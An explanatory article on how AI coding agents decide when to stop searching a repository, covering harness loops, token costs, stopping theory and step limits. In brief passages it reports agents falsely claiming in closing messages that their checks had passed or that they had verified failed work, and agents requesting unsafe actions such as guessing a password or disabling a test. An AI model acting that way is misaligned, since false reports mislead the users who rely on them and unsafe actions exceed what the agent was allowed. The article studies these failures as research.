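# How AI coding agents decide when to stop exploring, and what goes wrong when they search exhaustively before answering

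## How a coding agent works and what can end its run

*Designing agentic loops* (Willison, 2025) defines an agent as "something that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A coding agent is a language model that works on software this way. After a user gives it a task in plain language, it searches the repository (the folder that holds a project's source code), opens and edits files, and runs commands until something ends the run. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot CLI are all coding agents.

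That design doesn't fix how many times the loop runs. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 Claude Code and Codex sessions from the daily work of 43 developers. Half of the requests took two tool calls or fewer, the average was 10.8, and one in a hundred took 113 or more. An agent that stops too soon guesses at the answer or changes code it has not read. If it stops too late, it wastes time and money, and occasionally breaks something that was already right.

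### The loop, step by step

The pattern comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a language model writes down some reasoning, takes an action, reads the result and then reasons again. The experiments included question answering with a simple Wikipedia interface, and coding agents later adopted the pattern. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that seven used a ReAct loop as their main control structure, while several others ran something like it inside a larger plan. A few work differently. In Aider, for example, the model has no tools to call and the user picks the files, so the user decides when to stop searching.

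A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold or framework in some papers), assembles the prompt, runs the tools and enforces limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in OpenAI's agent. The harness sends the model its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message. If the reply contains a tool call (one request to read from or act on the environment), the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A reply with no tool call goes to the user and ends the loop.

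Suppose someone asks an agent, "what is the default request timeout in this repository?", and the repository is a small library for sending web requests. A run might go like this:

1. The model requests a text search for "timeout". The harness runs it and returns eleven matching lines in five files.
2. The model requests the file `client.py`, which contains the line `DEFAULT_TIMEOUT = 30`.
3. Another match, in `settings.py`, might override that value. The model requests that file too, and it turns out to change the timeout only for file uploads.
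4. The model replies in plain text, with no tool call: the default is 30 seconds, and the setting is in `client.py`.

In GitHub's *The agent loop*, a documentation page for Copilot CLI, the agent follows nearly the same steps to answer a question about how part of a codebase works. It searches once, does two rounds of reading and then answers. The recorded sequence of actions and results is called the run's trajectory.

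The agent had the correct number after step 2. Step 3 ruled out one possible error but did not change the answer. The agent could also have read the three matching files it had not opened (two test files and a changelog). Whether a file is worth opening depends partly on its contents, which the agent can only learn by opening it.

### Exploring, editing and verifying

Every tool call in the example is exploration, an action taken to learn about the environment without changing it. If the user had asked the agent to set the default to 60 seconds, the run would also have included an edit, normally followed by verification, a check that the change works.

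Researchers sort the steps of real runs along these lines, though their rules differ slightly. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) classifies each step by the tool and its arguments. It counts inspecting files, searching the repository and viewing changes in Git, the version-control program, as exploration, and running tests, writing extra test scripts and building the project as verification. The division is rough, because an agent may run a test to learn what the code does, or reread a file to check an edit it has just made.

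*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead divides runs into phases of work. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from Python projects, exploration (finding out what to change and where) took 30% of the rounds, fixing took 34% and validation took 17%. Setting up and closing down took the rest.

### Who can end a run

Three parties can decide that a run is over: the model, the harness, or a check from outside.

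By default, the model decides when a run ends. GitHub describes its harness as "purely mechanical": it executes whatever the model requests and calls the model again. The stopping rule, the condition under which the agent quits searching, therefore comes from the model's training and instructions, not from the program. Most ordinary runs end this way. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents had 80 steps for software repair tasks and nothing permanently blocked the work, 98.5% of runs finished within that budget.

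The harness can impose a budget, which is a limit on steps, tokens, time or money. The limit applies no matter how much of the work is done. Under the counting rule in Anthropic's developer documentation, the final text reply counts as a separate turn, so the timeout question needs four turns. With a limit of three, the run would stop after the agent had found the right number but before it could give the answer.

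An outside check uses a test suite, a second model or a person to decide whether the agent's work can end. According to Anthropic's guide to Claude Code, Claude stops when the work "looks done", and without a check to run, it has no other signal to go by. An outside check can also keep the agent from stopping, for instance through a script that makes it continue until the tests pass.

These deciders produce six kinds of ending:

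| Ending | What happens | With the timeout question, or a variant of it |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The model replies in text and requests no further tools | "30 seconds, in `client.py`" |
| Submission | The agent hands over changed code as finished | The user wanted 60 seconds and receives the edit |
| Question to the user | The agent needs a decision or a fact from a person | "Do you mean ordinary requests or uploads?" |
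| Abstention | The agent declines to answer or act because its grounds are too thin | "The value comes from a server I cannot reach, so I can't tell" |
| Exhausted budget | The harness cuts the run off at a ceiling | The limit falls after step 3 and no answer arrives |
| Error | Something breaks | The session crashes during the search |

Several of these endings look alike to the harness. Bolin points out that the message that ends the loop may be a follow-up question rather than an answer. A run can therefore end normally with its task unfinished. For this reason, GitHub uses one signal to show that the loop has stopped and a separate, optional one for the model to mark the task as complete.

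### Abstention and calibration

Abstention needs a slightly wider meaning for coding agents than for chatbots. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on language models, gives the usual definition of abstention as refusal to answer a query, which can be anything from a flat "I don't know" to an expression of uncertainty. *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts a reply that points out what is wrong with the question, but not a direct answer without sufficient caveats. A coding agent may need to withhold an edit. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) gives agents reports of bugs that the code no longer contains and counts any change to executable code as a failure.

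An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of a hundred answers it gives with 90% confidence, about ninety should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy, since an agent that is right only 60% of the time is still well calibrated if it states 60% confidence. Calibration matters for stopping because an agent whose confidence is far off has a poor basis for judging whether to open one more file.

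### Why later steps cost more

On every call in this kind of loop, the model reads the instructions, the tool definitions, the user's question, and all earlier tool calls with their results. In the timeout example, suppose the opening prompt has 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the search results add 1,000, the first file adds 3,000 and the second adds 2,000. Leaving out its own short replies, the model reads 10,000, 11,000, 14,000 and 16,000 tokens over the four calls. The total is 51,000 tokens, although the text itself is only 16,000 tokens long.

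In general, if the opening prompt has *P* tokens and each step adds *a* more, the *k*-th call reads *P* + (*k* − 1)*a* tokens, and *n* calls together read

*nP* + *a* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of steps.

Caching slows this growth. If a new prompt begins with exactly the same text as the last one, the provider can reuse the earlier computation, and Bolin notes that with such cache hits the computation needed to run the model grows linearly instead of quadratically. The user's bill still has a quadratic term, though a smaller one, because providers charge a reduced rate for the reread text. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening agents' histories, puts that rate at one-tenth of the fresh rate. With an opening prompt of 10,000 tokens and 1,000 more per step, the input for a 50-step run costs as much as roughly 226,000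 fresh tokens. The input for a 100-step run costs about three times as much, equivalent to roughly 693,000 fresh tokens.

Real sessions look much like this. In the sessions that Zhu and colleagues collected, the median step reread about 119,000 tokens, added 875 and produced 214. Even at a tenth of the price per token, the reread tokens cost more than thirteen times as much as the added ones. Across all the sessions, rereading accounted for 59.5% of the estimated cost and the model's output for 11.2%.

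Bai and colleagues followed one run round by round and found that the cost of rereading rose steadily, with spikes whenever the agent brought in new material by opening a file or running tests. This rise can't continue indefinitely because every model has a context window, a limit on how much text it can take into account at once. When the history nears that limit, many harnesses compact it, replacing older material with a summary, and the cost per step drops. One deliberately minimal agent in Rombaut's sample has no such mechanism and crashes instead, which is one way a run can end up in the last row of the table. Compaction limits the size of each prompt, but *Beyond Token Savings* makes clear that it doesn't limit the total over a run.

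According to Anthropic's guide, a model's performance degrades as its context window fills, and it forgets earlier instructions and makes more mistakes. Opening ten more files just to confirm an answer may therefore make that answer less reliable as well as more expensive.

### Stopping too early and stopping too late

An agent stops exploring too early when it answers or acts without enough evidence. In the timeout example, it would do this if it answered straight from the search results in step 1, perhaps from a line in a test file that sets some other value. *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer* (2026) uses the term "premature commitment" for an edit or submission made before the agent has examined the relevant evidence.

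Too little exploration seems to be common. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), the most frequent misbehaviour in all three groups of tasks was failing to read, or misreading, the files that an action depended on. The rate was 22% to 33% of cases in code generation and as high as 67.5% in file management, where some agents didn't check which files import which and deleted the wrong one. These figures include misreading as well as not reading, so they overstate how often agents explored too little.

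The opposite error is to continue after the job is done, or after it is clear that the agent cannot do it. Cim and colleagues measured the first case. They saved the state of the repository after every step, then ran the benchmark's tests, which the agents never saw, on each version to find when a correct fix first existed. In successful runs of their two main models, Qwen3-Coder and Laguna-XS.2, a median of 35% to 60% of the steps came after that point, and most of those steps went on verification and exploration. Not all of this was waste, because the agent cannot see the official tests and has to gather its own evidence that the fix works. But continuing also has risks. Across the settings they compared, in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct fix, later edits broke it and the run ended unsolved.

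Chen and colleagues studied the second case by planting obstacles in solvable repair tasks. Some needed a person to remove them, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change, and others went away on a retry. This design could reveal two errors: what they call a premature handoff, when an agent gives up without retrying, and over-persistence, when it keeps trying after its own tool results have shown that it needs outside help. On the obstacles that called for outside help, the agent collected enough evidence to establish the problem in 98.6% of runs, yet in 33.5% it kept going until the budget was gone. No fixed amount of persistence can be right for both kinds of obstacle, because an agent that hands over at the first error would fail the tasks where a retry works, and one that never hands over would fail the others.

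## When one more look is worth its cost

Statisticians and economists worked out rules for ending a search decades before coding agents existed. The rules weigh the resources another look uses against its chance of improving the final decision. The second quantity is the value of information, which *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes as the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. Opening `settings.py` in the timeout example had value in this sense because the file could have changed the answer, even though it didn't.

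### The timeout question with numbers

Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. After reading `client.py`, the agent assigns probability *q* to the default being 30 seconds. If it answers now, its expected score is *q* − (1 − *q*), or 2*q* − 1. Answering is at least as good as abstaining when *q* is 0.5 or more, which we assume here.

The agent could also open one more file first. This costs *c*, and with probability *d* the file reveals the truth. Otherwise the agent learns nothing and gives the answer it already had. Its expected score with the extra look is

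*d* + (1 − *d*)(2*q* − 1) − *c*

This beats answering at once when

2(1 − *q*)*d* > *c*

Here 1 − *q* is the chance that the current answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the look reveals the correct answer, and 2 is the gain from turning a −1 into a +1.

If *d* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.1, the break-even confidence, 1 − *c*/(2*d*), is 0.9. While `settings.py` is unread and might override the default, *q* could be 0.7. A look is then worth 0.30, three times *c*, so the agent should open the file. After the file turns out to affect only uploads, *q* might be 0.95. (In the model a revealing look would raise it to 1, but real files usually leave some doubt.) Another look is now worth 0.05, half of *c*, so the agent should answer without opening the test files or the changelog.

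One more look is worth most at *q* = 0.5, where answering and abstaining have the same expected score. Bickel's *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* cites a more general result from 1982 that, under certain conditions, perfect information is most valuable to someone indifferent between accepting and rejecting an option.

The break-even confidence depends on *c* and on the penalty for a wrong answer. The agent rereads a longer history at each step of a run, so *c* tends to rise. If it doubles to 0.2, the agent should stop at a confidence of 0.8. A larger penalty justifies more looking. For example, if a wrong answer scored −9, the look at *q* = 0.95 would be worth 0.25 and the agent should make it.

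### Useless results and free looks

The formula leaves out the looks that the agent has already made, because the effort spent on them can't be recovered. If *d* stays at 0.5, then according to the formula the agent should open another file after twenty useless ones, just as it should after none. A sensible agent stops because a run of useless files lowers *d*, since it is evidence that the next file will be useless too.

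Suppose the agent starts with no idea how informative the repository is and treats every value of *d* from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its estimate of *d* starts at 1/2 and drops to 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* useless looks. With *q* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, the calculation runs as follows:

| Useless looks so far | Estimate of *d* | Value of the next look |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
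| 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.14 | 0.09 |

After four useless looks the fifth only breaks even. The agent should then answer "30 seconds" and add that it is about 70% sure. It has not become any more confident, but it has learned that more searching is unlikely to help. (An empty search can also change *q* itself, if the agent had expected to find something there.)

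When *c* = 0, another look is worth taking whenever *q* is below 1 and *d* is above 0, so the agent should search until it is certain or has nothing informative left to open. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, makes the same point about statistical tests, which could choose between two different hypotheses with no chance of error if they had infinite data. By this formula, an agent whose training and instructions don't penalize extra steps therefore has no reason to stop while any doubt remains.

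The calculation covers only one step ahead, so an agent that follows it can stop too soon. Suppose a start-up script contains nothing about timeouts but names the configuration file that the program loads, which is certain to settle the question. At *q* = 0.7, the one-step rule would skip the script because reading it alone is worth nothing and costs 0.1, even though reading both files is worth 0.6 and costs 0.2.

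The model also makes every look all or nothing, whereas most files only shift the odds.

### Wald's sequential test

The standard treatment of partial evidence came from a wartime problem in weapons testing, recounted in QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*. The US Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs, with the number of rounds fixed in advance at, say, 1,000. Garret Schuyler, a Navy captain, objected that an experienced officer could often see after a few hundred rounds which design was better. The economists Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis could not fully solve the problem and took it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the resulting theory in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

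The test chooses between two hypotheses, *H*₀ and *H*₁. After each observation *x*, the tester updates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence so far is under *H*₁ than under *H*₀:

Λₙ = [*f*₁(*x*₁)/*f*₀(*x*₁)] × … × [*f*₁(*x*ₙ)/*f*₀(*x*ₙ)]

The tester accepts *H*₁ if the ratio reaches an upper threshold *A*, accepts *H*₀ if it falls to a lower threshold *B*, and takes another observation if it lies between them. Wald's approximations for the thresholds are

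*A* = (1 − β)/α and *B* = β/(1 − α)

where α is the tolerated chance of accepting *H*₁ when *H*₀ is true, and β is the tolerated chance of the reverse mistake.

For the timeout question, let *H*₁ be "ordinary requests use 30 seconds" and *H*₀ be "something overrides it". If the agent tolerates a 5% chance of either mistake, the thresholds are 19 and 1/19. Suppose it collects small clues, such as a comment or a line in a test, that each point the right way three times out of four. Each clue in favour of 30 seconds multiplies the ratio by 3, and each clue against divides it by 3. The agent stops when one side leads by three clues, because a lead of two gives a ratio of only 9, while a lead of three gives 27, which is past the threshold. This takes about 5.6 clues on average and gives a wrong answer once in 28 cases. If the agent instead fixed the number of clues in advance and went with the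 majority, it would need nine to get its error below 5%.

Wald and Wolfowitz's *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (1948) proved that no other test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test. In many cases it uses at least 50% fewer observations than a fixed-sample test, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Sequential probability ratio test*.

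Wald's thresholds are based on error rates, but they can also be based on costs. QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* assigns a cost to each observation and each kind of mistake, and the best policy is again Wald's test. In its main example, a mistake costs 25 and an observation 1.25, and the decision maker should keep observing while the probability of *H*₁ is between 0.256 and 0.794. In 500 simulated runs, this policy took 2.82 observations on average and led to the right decision 80% of the time. More observations would have made the decisions more accurate, but the improvement would not have been worth the added cost. An agent can therefore search optimally and still be wrong, so a wrong answer alone is poor evidence that it stopped too early.

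Doubling the penalty for each observation led to fewer observations and more mistakes. If the two mistakes carry losses *L*₀ and *L*₁, QuantEcon shows that the decision maker should not look at all, whatever their current belief, once the penalty *c* reaches *L*₀*L*₁/(*L*₀ + *L*₁). In the timeout example, a wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, so the limit is (2 × 2)/(2 + 2) = 1 point. The one-look formula gives the same limit when the agent is completely undecided (*q* = 0.5) and the look is certain to reveal the truth (*d* = 1).

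### Weitzman's boxes

Wald's tester repeats one kind of observation and only has to decide when to stop. A coding agent also has to choose which files to open, and some are longer or more promising than others. Weitzman (1979) solved a problem of this kind in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. A searcher, Pandora, faces several closed boxes, each with its own opening cost *c* and its own probability distribution for the reward *x* inside. She can open any number of boxes in any order, but keeps only the best reward.

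Each box gets a reservation value *z*. If Pandora already held a reward of exactly *z*, opening the box would just break even. Leaving out the discount that Weitzman applies for delay, *z* solves

*c* = E[max(*x* − *z*, 0)]

The right-hand side is the average amount by which the contents would exceed *z*, counting zero when they fall short. Pandora should open the closed box with the highest reservation value, and stop once the best reward found so far exceeds the reservation value of every closed box. The rule is simple because each box's reservation value depends only on that box. For a box that holds a prize *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, *z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

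Applied to the timeout question, the prize is the score of 1 for an answer known to be right, and the reward in hand is the 2*q* − 1 that the agent expects if it answers now. Suppose the agent has these options:

| Look | Chance it settles the question | Cost | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open `settings.py` | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Run the test suite | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Open the changelog | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

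At *q* = 0.7, answering now is worth 0.4. The agent should open `settings.py`, run the tests if that doesn't settle the question, and then answer without opening the changelog. The tests are more likely to settle the question, but they come second because they take four times as much effort. At *q* = 0.95, answering now is worth 0.9, so the agent should answer immediately. For `settings.py` alone, the rule gives the same break-even confidence as the one-look formula, 0.9.

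The best search order can start with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a company can develop either or both of two technologies but will use only one. Alpha costs 15 and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. Alpha also takes half as long. Developed alone, alpha is worth 55.5 and omega 19.7, yet the best plan is to start with omega, because a saving of 240 would end the search. The advantage is small (56.3, against 55.9 for starting with alpha). Similarly, a file that probably contains nothing useful can be worth opening early if a hit would let the agent stop searching.

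Weitzman also shows that this order depends on the company being free to continue after developing the first technology. If it could develop only one, it should choose alpha. A tight step limit should therefore change which files an agent opens first, as well as how many it opens.

In Weitzman's Pandora's box problem, the searcher must open a box before taking it, whereas a coding agent can answer or edit without reading the relevant file. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval (2017) lets the searcher take one unopened box and finds that the order of opening boxes and the stopping rule can then both differ from Weitzman's. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) use a similar variant to test whether language models weigh the cost of looking against their uncertainty.

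### Stopping at good enough

These rules require numbers that a searcher may not have. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that real decision makers don't generally know what further search will cost, and he proposed a less demanding rule. Under this rule, which Simon called satisficing, the searcher sets an aspiration level, examines options one at a time and takes the first that meets that level. In one of his examples, a person selling a house starts with a high acceptance price and adjusts it as offers come in, "without ever making probability calculations".

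*Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (Simon, 1978) contrasts satisficing with the economist George Stigler's approach, in which the searcher continues until the cost of more search equals its return. The timeout formula follows Stigler's approach. Simon objected that estimating those costs and returns can be as hard as the original decision.

A coding agent could satisfice with a rule such as "stop when one file defines the value and no other match could change it". The agent can apply this rule without estimating *q*, *d* or *c*, but the result depends heavily on how demanding the rule is. "Stop when a file defines the value" would stop the agent at `client.py`, before it had checked for an override. "Stop when every mention of a timeout has an explanation" would make it read all five files. If the value is on a server that the agent cannot reach, reading more files will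 not satisfy either rule.

Simon proposed that searchers lower their aspirations when satisfactory options are hard to find. They can also keep their aspirations and consider a wider set of options, which Simon associated with persistence. The over-persistence that Chen and colleagues observed looks like widening the search without lowering the aspiration at all. For an agent, a lower aspiration might mean settling for a partial answer or a clear report of what blocks the work.

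### Why code is harder than boxes

Files in a repository can depend on one another, unlike Weitzman's boxes. Suppose three test files support the 30-second answer, but all three copy the number from `client.py`. Starting from even odds, an agent that treats them as independent multiplies 3 × 3 × 3 and arrives at 27 to 1, or 96% confidence. If the second and third files add no evidence, the correct odds are 3 to 1, or 75%. The agent is overconfident and stops too early. Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that Wald's thresholds still limit the error rate when observations depend on one another. However, the agent must compute the likelihood ratio correctly, which is harder because it has to know which files share an origin.

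Dependence can also make a look more valuable. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should favour a box whose contents reveal a lot about the others, but saw no simple rule for doing so except in elementary cases. Such boxes are common in code. A file's import lines show which modules it uses, and a build script shows which folders go into the finished program. Reading one of these files may not answer the question, but it changes *d* for dozens of others.

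An agent also has to estimate *d* from experience, and both overestimates and underestimates lower its score. With *q* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.1, a look is worthwhile only if *d* is above one in six. An agent that believes *d* is 0.5 when it is 0.05 loses 0.07 points on every file it opens. *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative* (Adam, 1999) shows that reservation values remain optimal for a large class of rules for learning about the options during the search. But the searcher still has to learn well. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) points out that stopping well means predicting the value of continuing, and that language models without special training struggle even to predict their own chance of success.

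Finally, Pandora can see all the boxes from the start, while a coding agent often begins with a folder listing or a text search and discovers files as it goes. Each file may mention three new ones, so the list of unopened files can grow faster than the agent reads. An agent that reads until the list is empty may never stop, even when none of the new files is worth opening.

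## Step limits, finish signals and completion checks in the harness

The stopping rules in the previous section depend on the probability that the current answer is right and the probability that further exploration will settle the question. An ordinary harness doesn't have these probabilities, but it can count steps, tokens, seconds and dollars, compare a tool call with earlier ones, run a test suite or query a second model. Developers use these operations to end runs and sometimes to prolong them.

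### Loops that leave no room for more searching

A harness can end exploration by taking the search tools away. AutoCodeRover, one of the 13 agents in Rombaut's source-code study, works in phases. Its search agent has eight read-only tools and at most 15 rounds to use them. A separate patch agent, which has no search tools, then writes the fix from what the search agent found.

Agentless runs ten scripts in a fixed order, so the model never has to decide whether it has searched enough. The scripts narrow the search from files to classes and functions and then to lines. They then ask the model for candidate patches and pick one by majority vote. No script can send the work back to an earlier stage, so if the first stage picks the wrong file, the later ones cannot correct it.

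In the seven ReAct agents, the loop ends when the model signals completion or exhausts a budget. Mini-swe-agent, the minimal agent in the sample, uses exceptions (signals that interrupt a program's normal flow) named `Submitted`, `LimitsExceeded` and `FormatError`. The outer loop catches each one, adds its message to the history and then either continues or ends the run. Prometheus, an agent that moves between stages and can return to earlier ones, relies on step limits to guarantee that it finishes. The limits are 30 steps for one part of its bug-fixing process and 150 for the part that reproduces the bug, and they are higher for runs that compare many candidate fixes.

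Rombaut did not measure how well these designs perform, but the study explains why step counts from different agents are hard to compare. When short runs succeed more often than long ones, the cause may be a harness that ends runs early, a better search method or a low step limit.

### Finish signals

The simplest finish signal is a reply with no tool call, as in the timeout example, but a model can send one by accident, for instance by announcing its next step without taking it. Some harnesses therefore require an explicit signal. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, agents finish by calling a tool named `task_complete`. A plain-text reply uses a step but doesn't end the run unless the model sends three in a row, which counts as hitting a limit. Other harnesses use a shell command. In one prompt, *Lean4Agent* (2026) instructs the agent to create a patch file, verify it and submit it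 with one exact command.

With an explicit signal, an agent may do the work and never hand it over. nilenso's *Reference Tables* sort 1,460 runs on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark than SWE-bench Verified, by how they ended:

| Ending | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Submitted, no error | 643 | 438 |
| Submitted, but with an error such as a timeout or a cost limit | 75 | 185 |
| Never submitted | 12 | 107 |
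| All runs | 730 | 730 |
| Solved | 319 | 265 |

GPT-5 solved 54 fewer tasks than Sonnet 4.5 and submitted nothing for 107. Some of the gap may come from working fixes that GPT-5 wrote but never submitted, though these counts don't show how many of the 107 runs contained one.

A submission is also weak evidence that the work is right. In *GameSWE* (2026), agents changed the code of computer games they could not run. In 432 of the 617 failed attempts, the agent submitted the work as complete. In at least 191, it stated in its closing message that its own checks had passed or that it had verified the work. Those checks were syntax checks, text searches and mock set-ups built on the agent's own assumptions about the game.

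Agents also need a way to stop without claiming success. Chen and colleagues' basic set-up let an agent finish and mark its work as unverified. They then added a tool, `escalate_to_human`, that ends the run and files a ticket describing the obstacle, what the agent tried and what help it needs. With the tool, the share of runs that exhausted their budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. The share in which the agent had enough evidence of the obstacle but then requested an unsafe action, such as guessing a password or disabling a test, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The tool came with instructions and made clear that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable, so the wording may explain some of the effect.

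The benefit was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which rarely called the tool. A few agents also escalated on tasks where a retry would have worked. Nearly all the tickets named the obstacle, but 35.7% only partly described the agent's progress and what it had verified, information the next person would need to take over.

### Ceilings on steps, time, tokens and money

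A step limit usually counts calls to the model, so an agent can save steps by combining several searches in one shell command. A time limit penalizes an agent whose project has a slow test suite. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents a chain of 20 requests on the same repository, with unlimited model calls but only 7,200 seconds of tool execution for the whole chain.

Some step limits are only a precaution. *Partial Routing* (2026) studies a lead model that hands parts of a job to worker models. The lead can take up to 300 steps, and each worker can take up to 35 or 120 per hand-off, depending on the benchmark. A worker that reaches its limit reports back to the lead. No lead model or model working alone reached 300 steps on the tasks held out for the final comparison.

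A limit can affect an agent that knows about it, even if no run reaches the limit. In *OWE-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus did less work and scored lower when its time limit was halved, and did more work and scored higher when the limit was doubled. It didn't use up the time in either case.

Papers differ in how they score a run that reaches its limit. *OPAL* (2026), in which agents improve libraries of computer-checked proofs, warns the agent once at 80% of its turns and grades the files as they stand at the end. *Partial Routing* also grades whatever state the run leaves. *SWE-Time* (2026), a benchmark on the history of repositories, counts a run as a failure if it produces no correct submission within an hour. *BOBA* gives the whole chain a score of 0 if the agent runs out of tool time or fills its context window. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), which tests spreadsheet work rather than coding, counts a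 run that reaches 200 turns as an empty response but leaves a run that reaches 60 minutes out of the average.

The rule for scoring runs that hit a time limit doesn't always affect a study's conclusions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) compared ways of compacting an agent's history, and nine of its runs hit a 90-minute cap. The researchers graded those runs on the work they had committed, then tried two other scoring rules. The number of successes for each method changed by at most two, and every statistical conclusion held.

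*Done, But Still Working* (2026) found larger shifts when it graded the patch that the agent submitted instead of the change recorded in the repository. The base agent's success rate fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points on three sets of runs and rose by 2.6 points on a fourth. Many of the submitted patches failed to apply to the code. But the recorded change leaves out new files and any edits that the agent had already staged for a Git commit.

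Grading the repository measures what a user would find there after the cutoff. Grading only submissions also tests whether the agent can submit in time. Researchers studying when agents stop need both measures, because only the first counts a working fix that the agent never submitted.

### What turn limits save and what they lose

Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, measured how turn limits affect cost and success. They ran an open-source agent, TRAE Agent, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with three leading models of the time. The agents first worked without a limit and finished by calling a tool named `task_done`. Gao and Peng then set limits at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the turns each model had used. These were about 44, 52 and 64 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, 19, 29 and 45 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 39, 50 and 66 for GPT 4.1. After every tool result, a reminder gave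 the number of turns left.

In a further set-up, the agent started with a lower limit and received extra turns once if it ran out. Because there were 100 tasks, the number solved is also the percentage:

| Turn limit | Claude 4 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 solved, $585 | 63 solved, $408 | 62 solved, $322 |
| 25th percentile | 60, $313 | 26, $51 | 49, $120 |
| 50th percentile | 63, $384 | 52, $82 | 57, $163 |
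| 75th percentile | 71, $447 | 65, $129 | 57, $198 |
| 25th, extended to 50th | 64, $324 | 55, $78 | 57, $123 |
| 50th, extended to 75th | 70, $387 | 64, $98 | 59, $174 |

Gao and Peng recommend setting the turn limit at the 75th percentile, where costs fell by 24% to 68% and the change in tasks solved ranged from five fewer to two more. Without that limit, Claude solved four more tasks but cost another $138, or about $35 per additional task. The average cost per solved task without a limit was $7.80.

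The limit saved the most with Gemini, cutting its cost by 68% even though its total number of turns fell by only 28%. Cost fell more than turns because the limit removed the longest runs, in which the model reread the most text. Gao and Peng attribute Gemini's high cost without a limit mainly to its wordy reasoning, but at the prices they list, all of its output cost at most $65 of the $408, so most of the bill was for input.

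With the limit set at the 25th percentile, Gemini produced no patch on 63 tasks, GPT 4.1 on 26 and Claude on 16. Without a limit, every model produced a patch for every task. The paper describes saving a patch when the agent calls `task_done` but doesn't mention collecting unfinished edits, so some of the tasks without a patch may have had usable edits that weren't saved.

Extending the limit on demand cost 6% to 24% less than granting the same maximum from the start, and the number of solved tasks changed by −1 to +3. The saving has to come mostly from agents working differently when the reminder shows a lower number, because an easy task that needs 30 turns costs the same under a limit of 44 as under a limit of 52. Gao and Peng's explanation is instead that a high fixed limit wastes turns on easy tasks.

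One pair of runs fits that reading. Both were on a task from Django, a web framework. In the first, Claude had a fixed limit of 64 turns. It surveyed many files, spent more than 30 turns on a test script covering 15 classes at once, and ran out of turns without a patch. In the second, Claude had 52 turns and an extension of 12. It went straight to the relevant files, finished the edits by turn 52, and used the extra turns to test and submit them.

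In another pair, from the mathematics library SymPy, Gemini without a limit misread an error message and spent dozens of turns fixing bugs it had introduced. It failed after 82 turns, while the run with a 75th-percentile limit succeeded in 35. Gao and Peng conclude that moderate pressure keeps an agent focused. The difference might also be due to luck, since a model can misread an error message on one attempt and not on the next.

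The overall results also need caution because Gao and Peng ran each setting only once, and with 100 tasks chance alone can easily move a solve rate by four or five points. Gemini's rise from 63 to 65 is therefore no evidence that a limit improves its work, although its fall to 26 is far too large to be chance. They turned caching off, which makes long runs look more expensive than they usually are. They also never tested the limit and the reminder separately.

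The reported turn totals also seem inconsistent with the paper's retry rule, which gave an agent up to three attempts to produce a patch. Three full attempts on each of the 63 tasks where Gemini produced no patch would have taken about 3,600 turns, but the paper reports 1,749 for all 100 tasks. Either the retries didn't happen or the totals leave them out. If the totals leave them out, the tight limits saved less than the table suggests.

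### Detectors of repeated actions

A ceiling stops a stuck agent only after it has used its whole allowance. A loop detector is meant to catch the agent sooner by comparing each tool call with recent ones. After a set number of matches, it stops the run or warns the model. *GDP.xlsx* runs its agents with a stuck detector and grades any run the detector stops as an empty response.

Choosing how many matches should stop a run is hard. In one of Chen and colleagues' conditions, the sandbox (the isolated environment where the agent's commands run) fails twice and then recovers. A detector that stopped the run after two identical failures would end a task that the agent could have finished.

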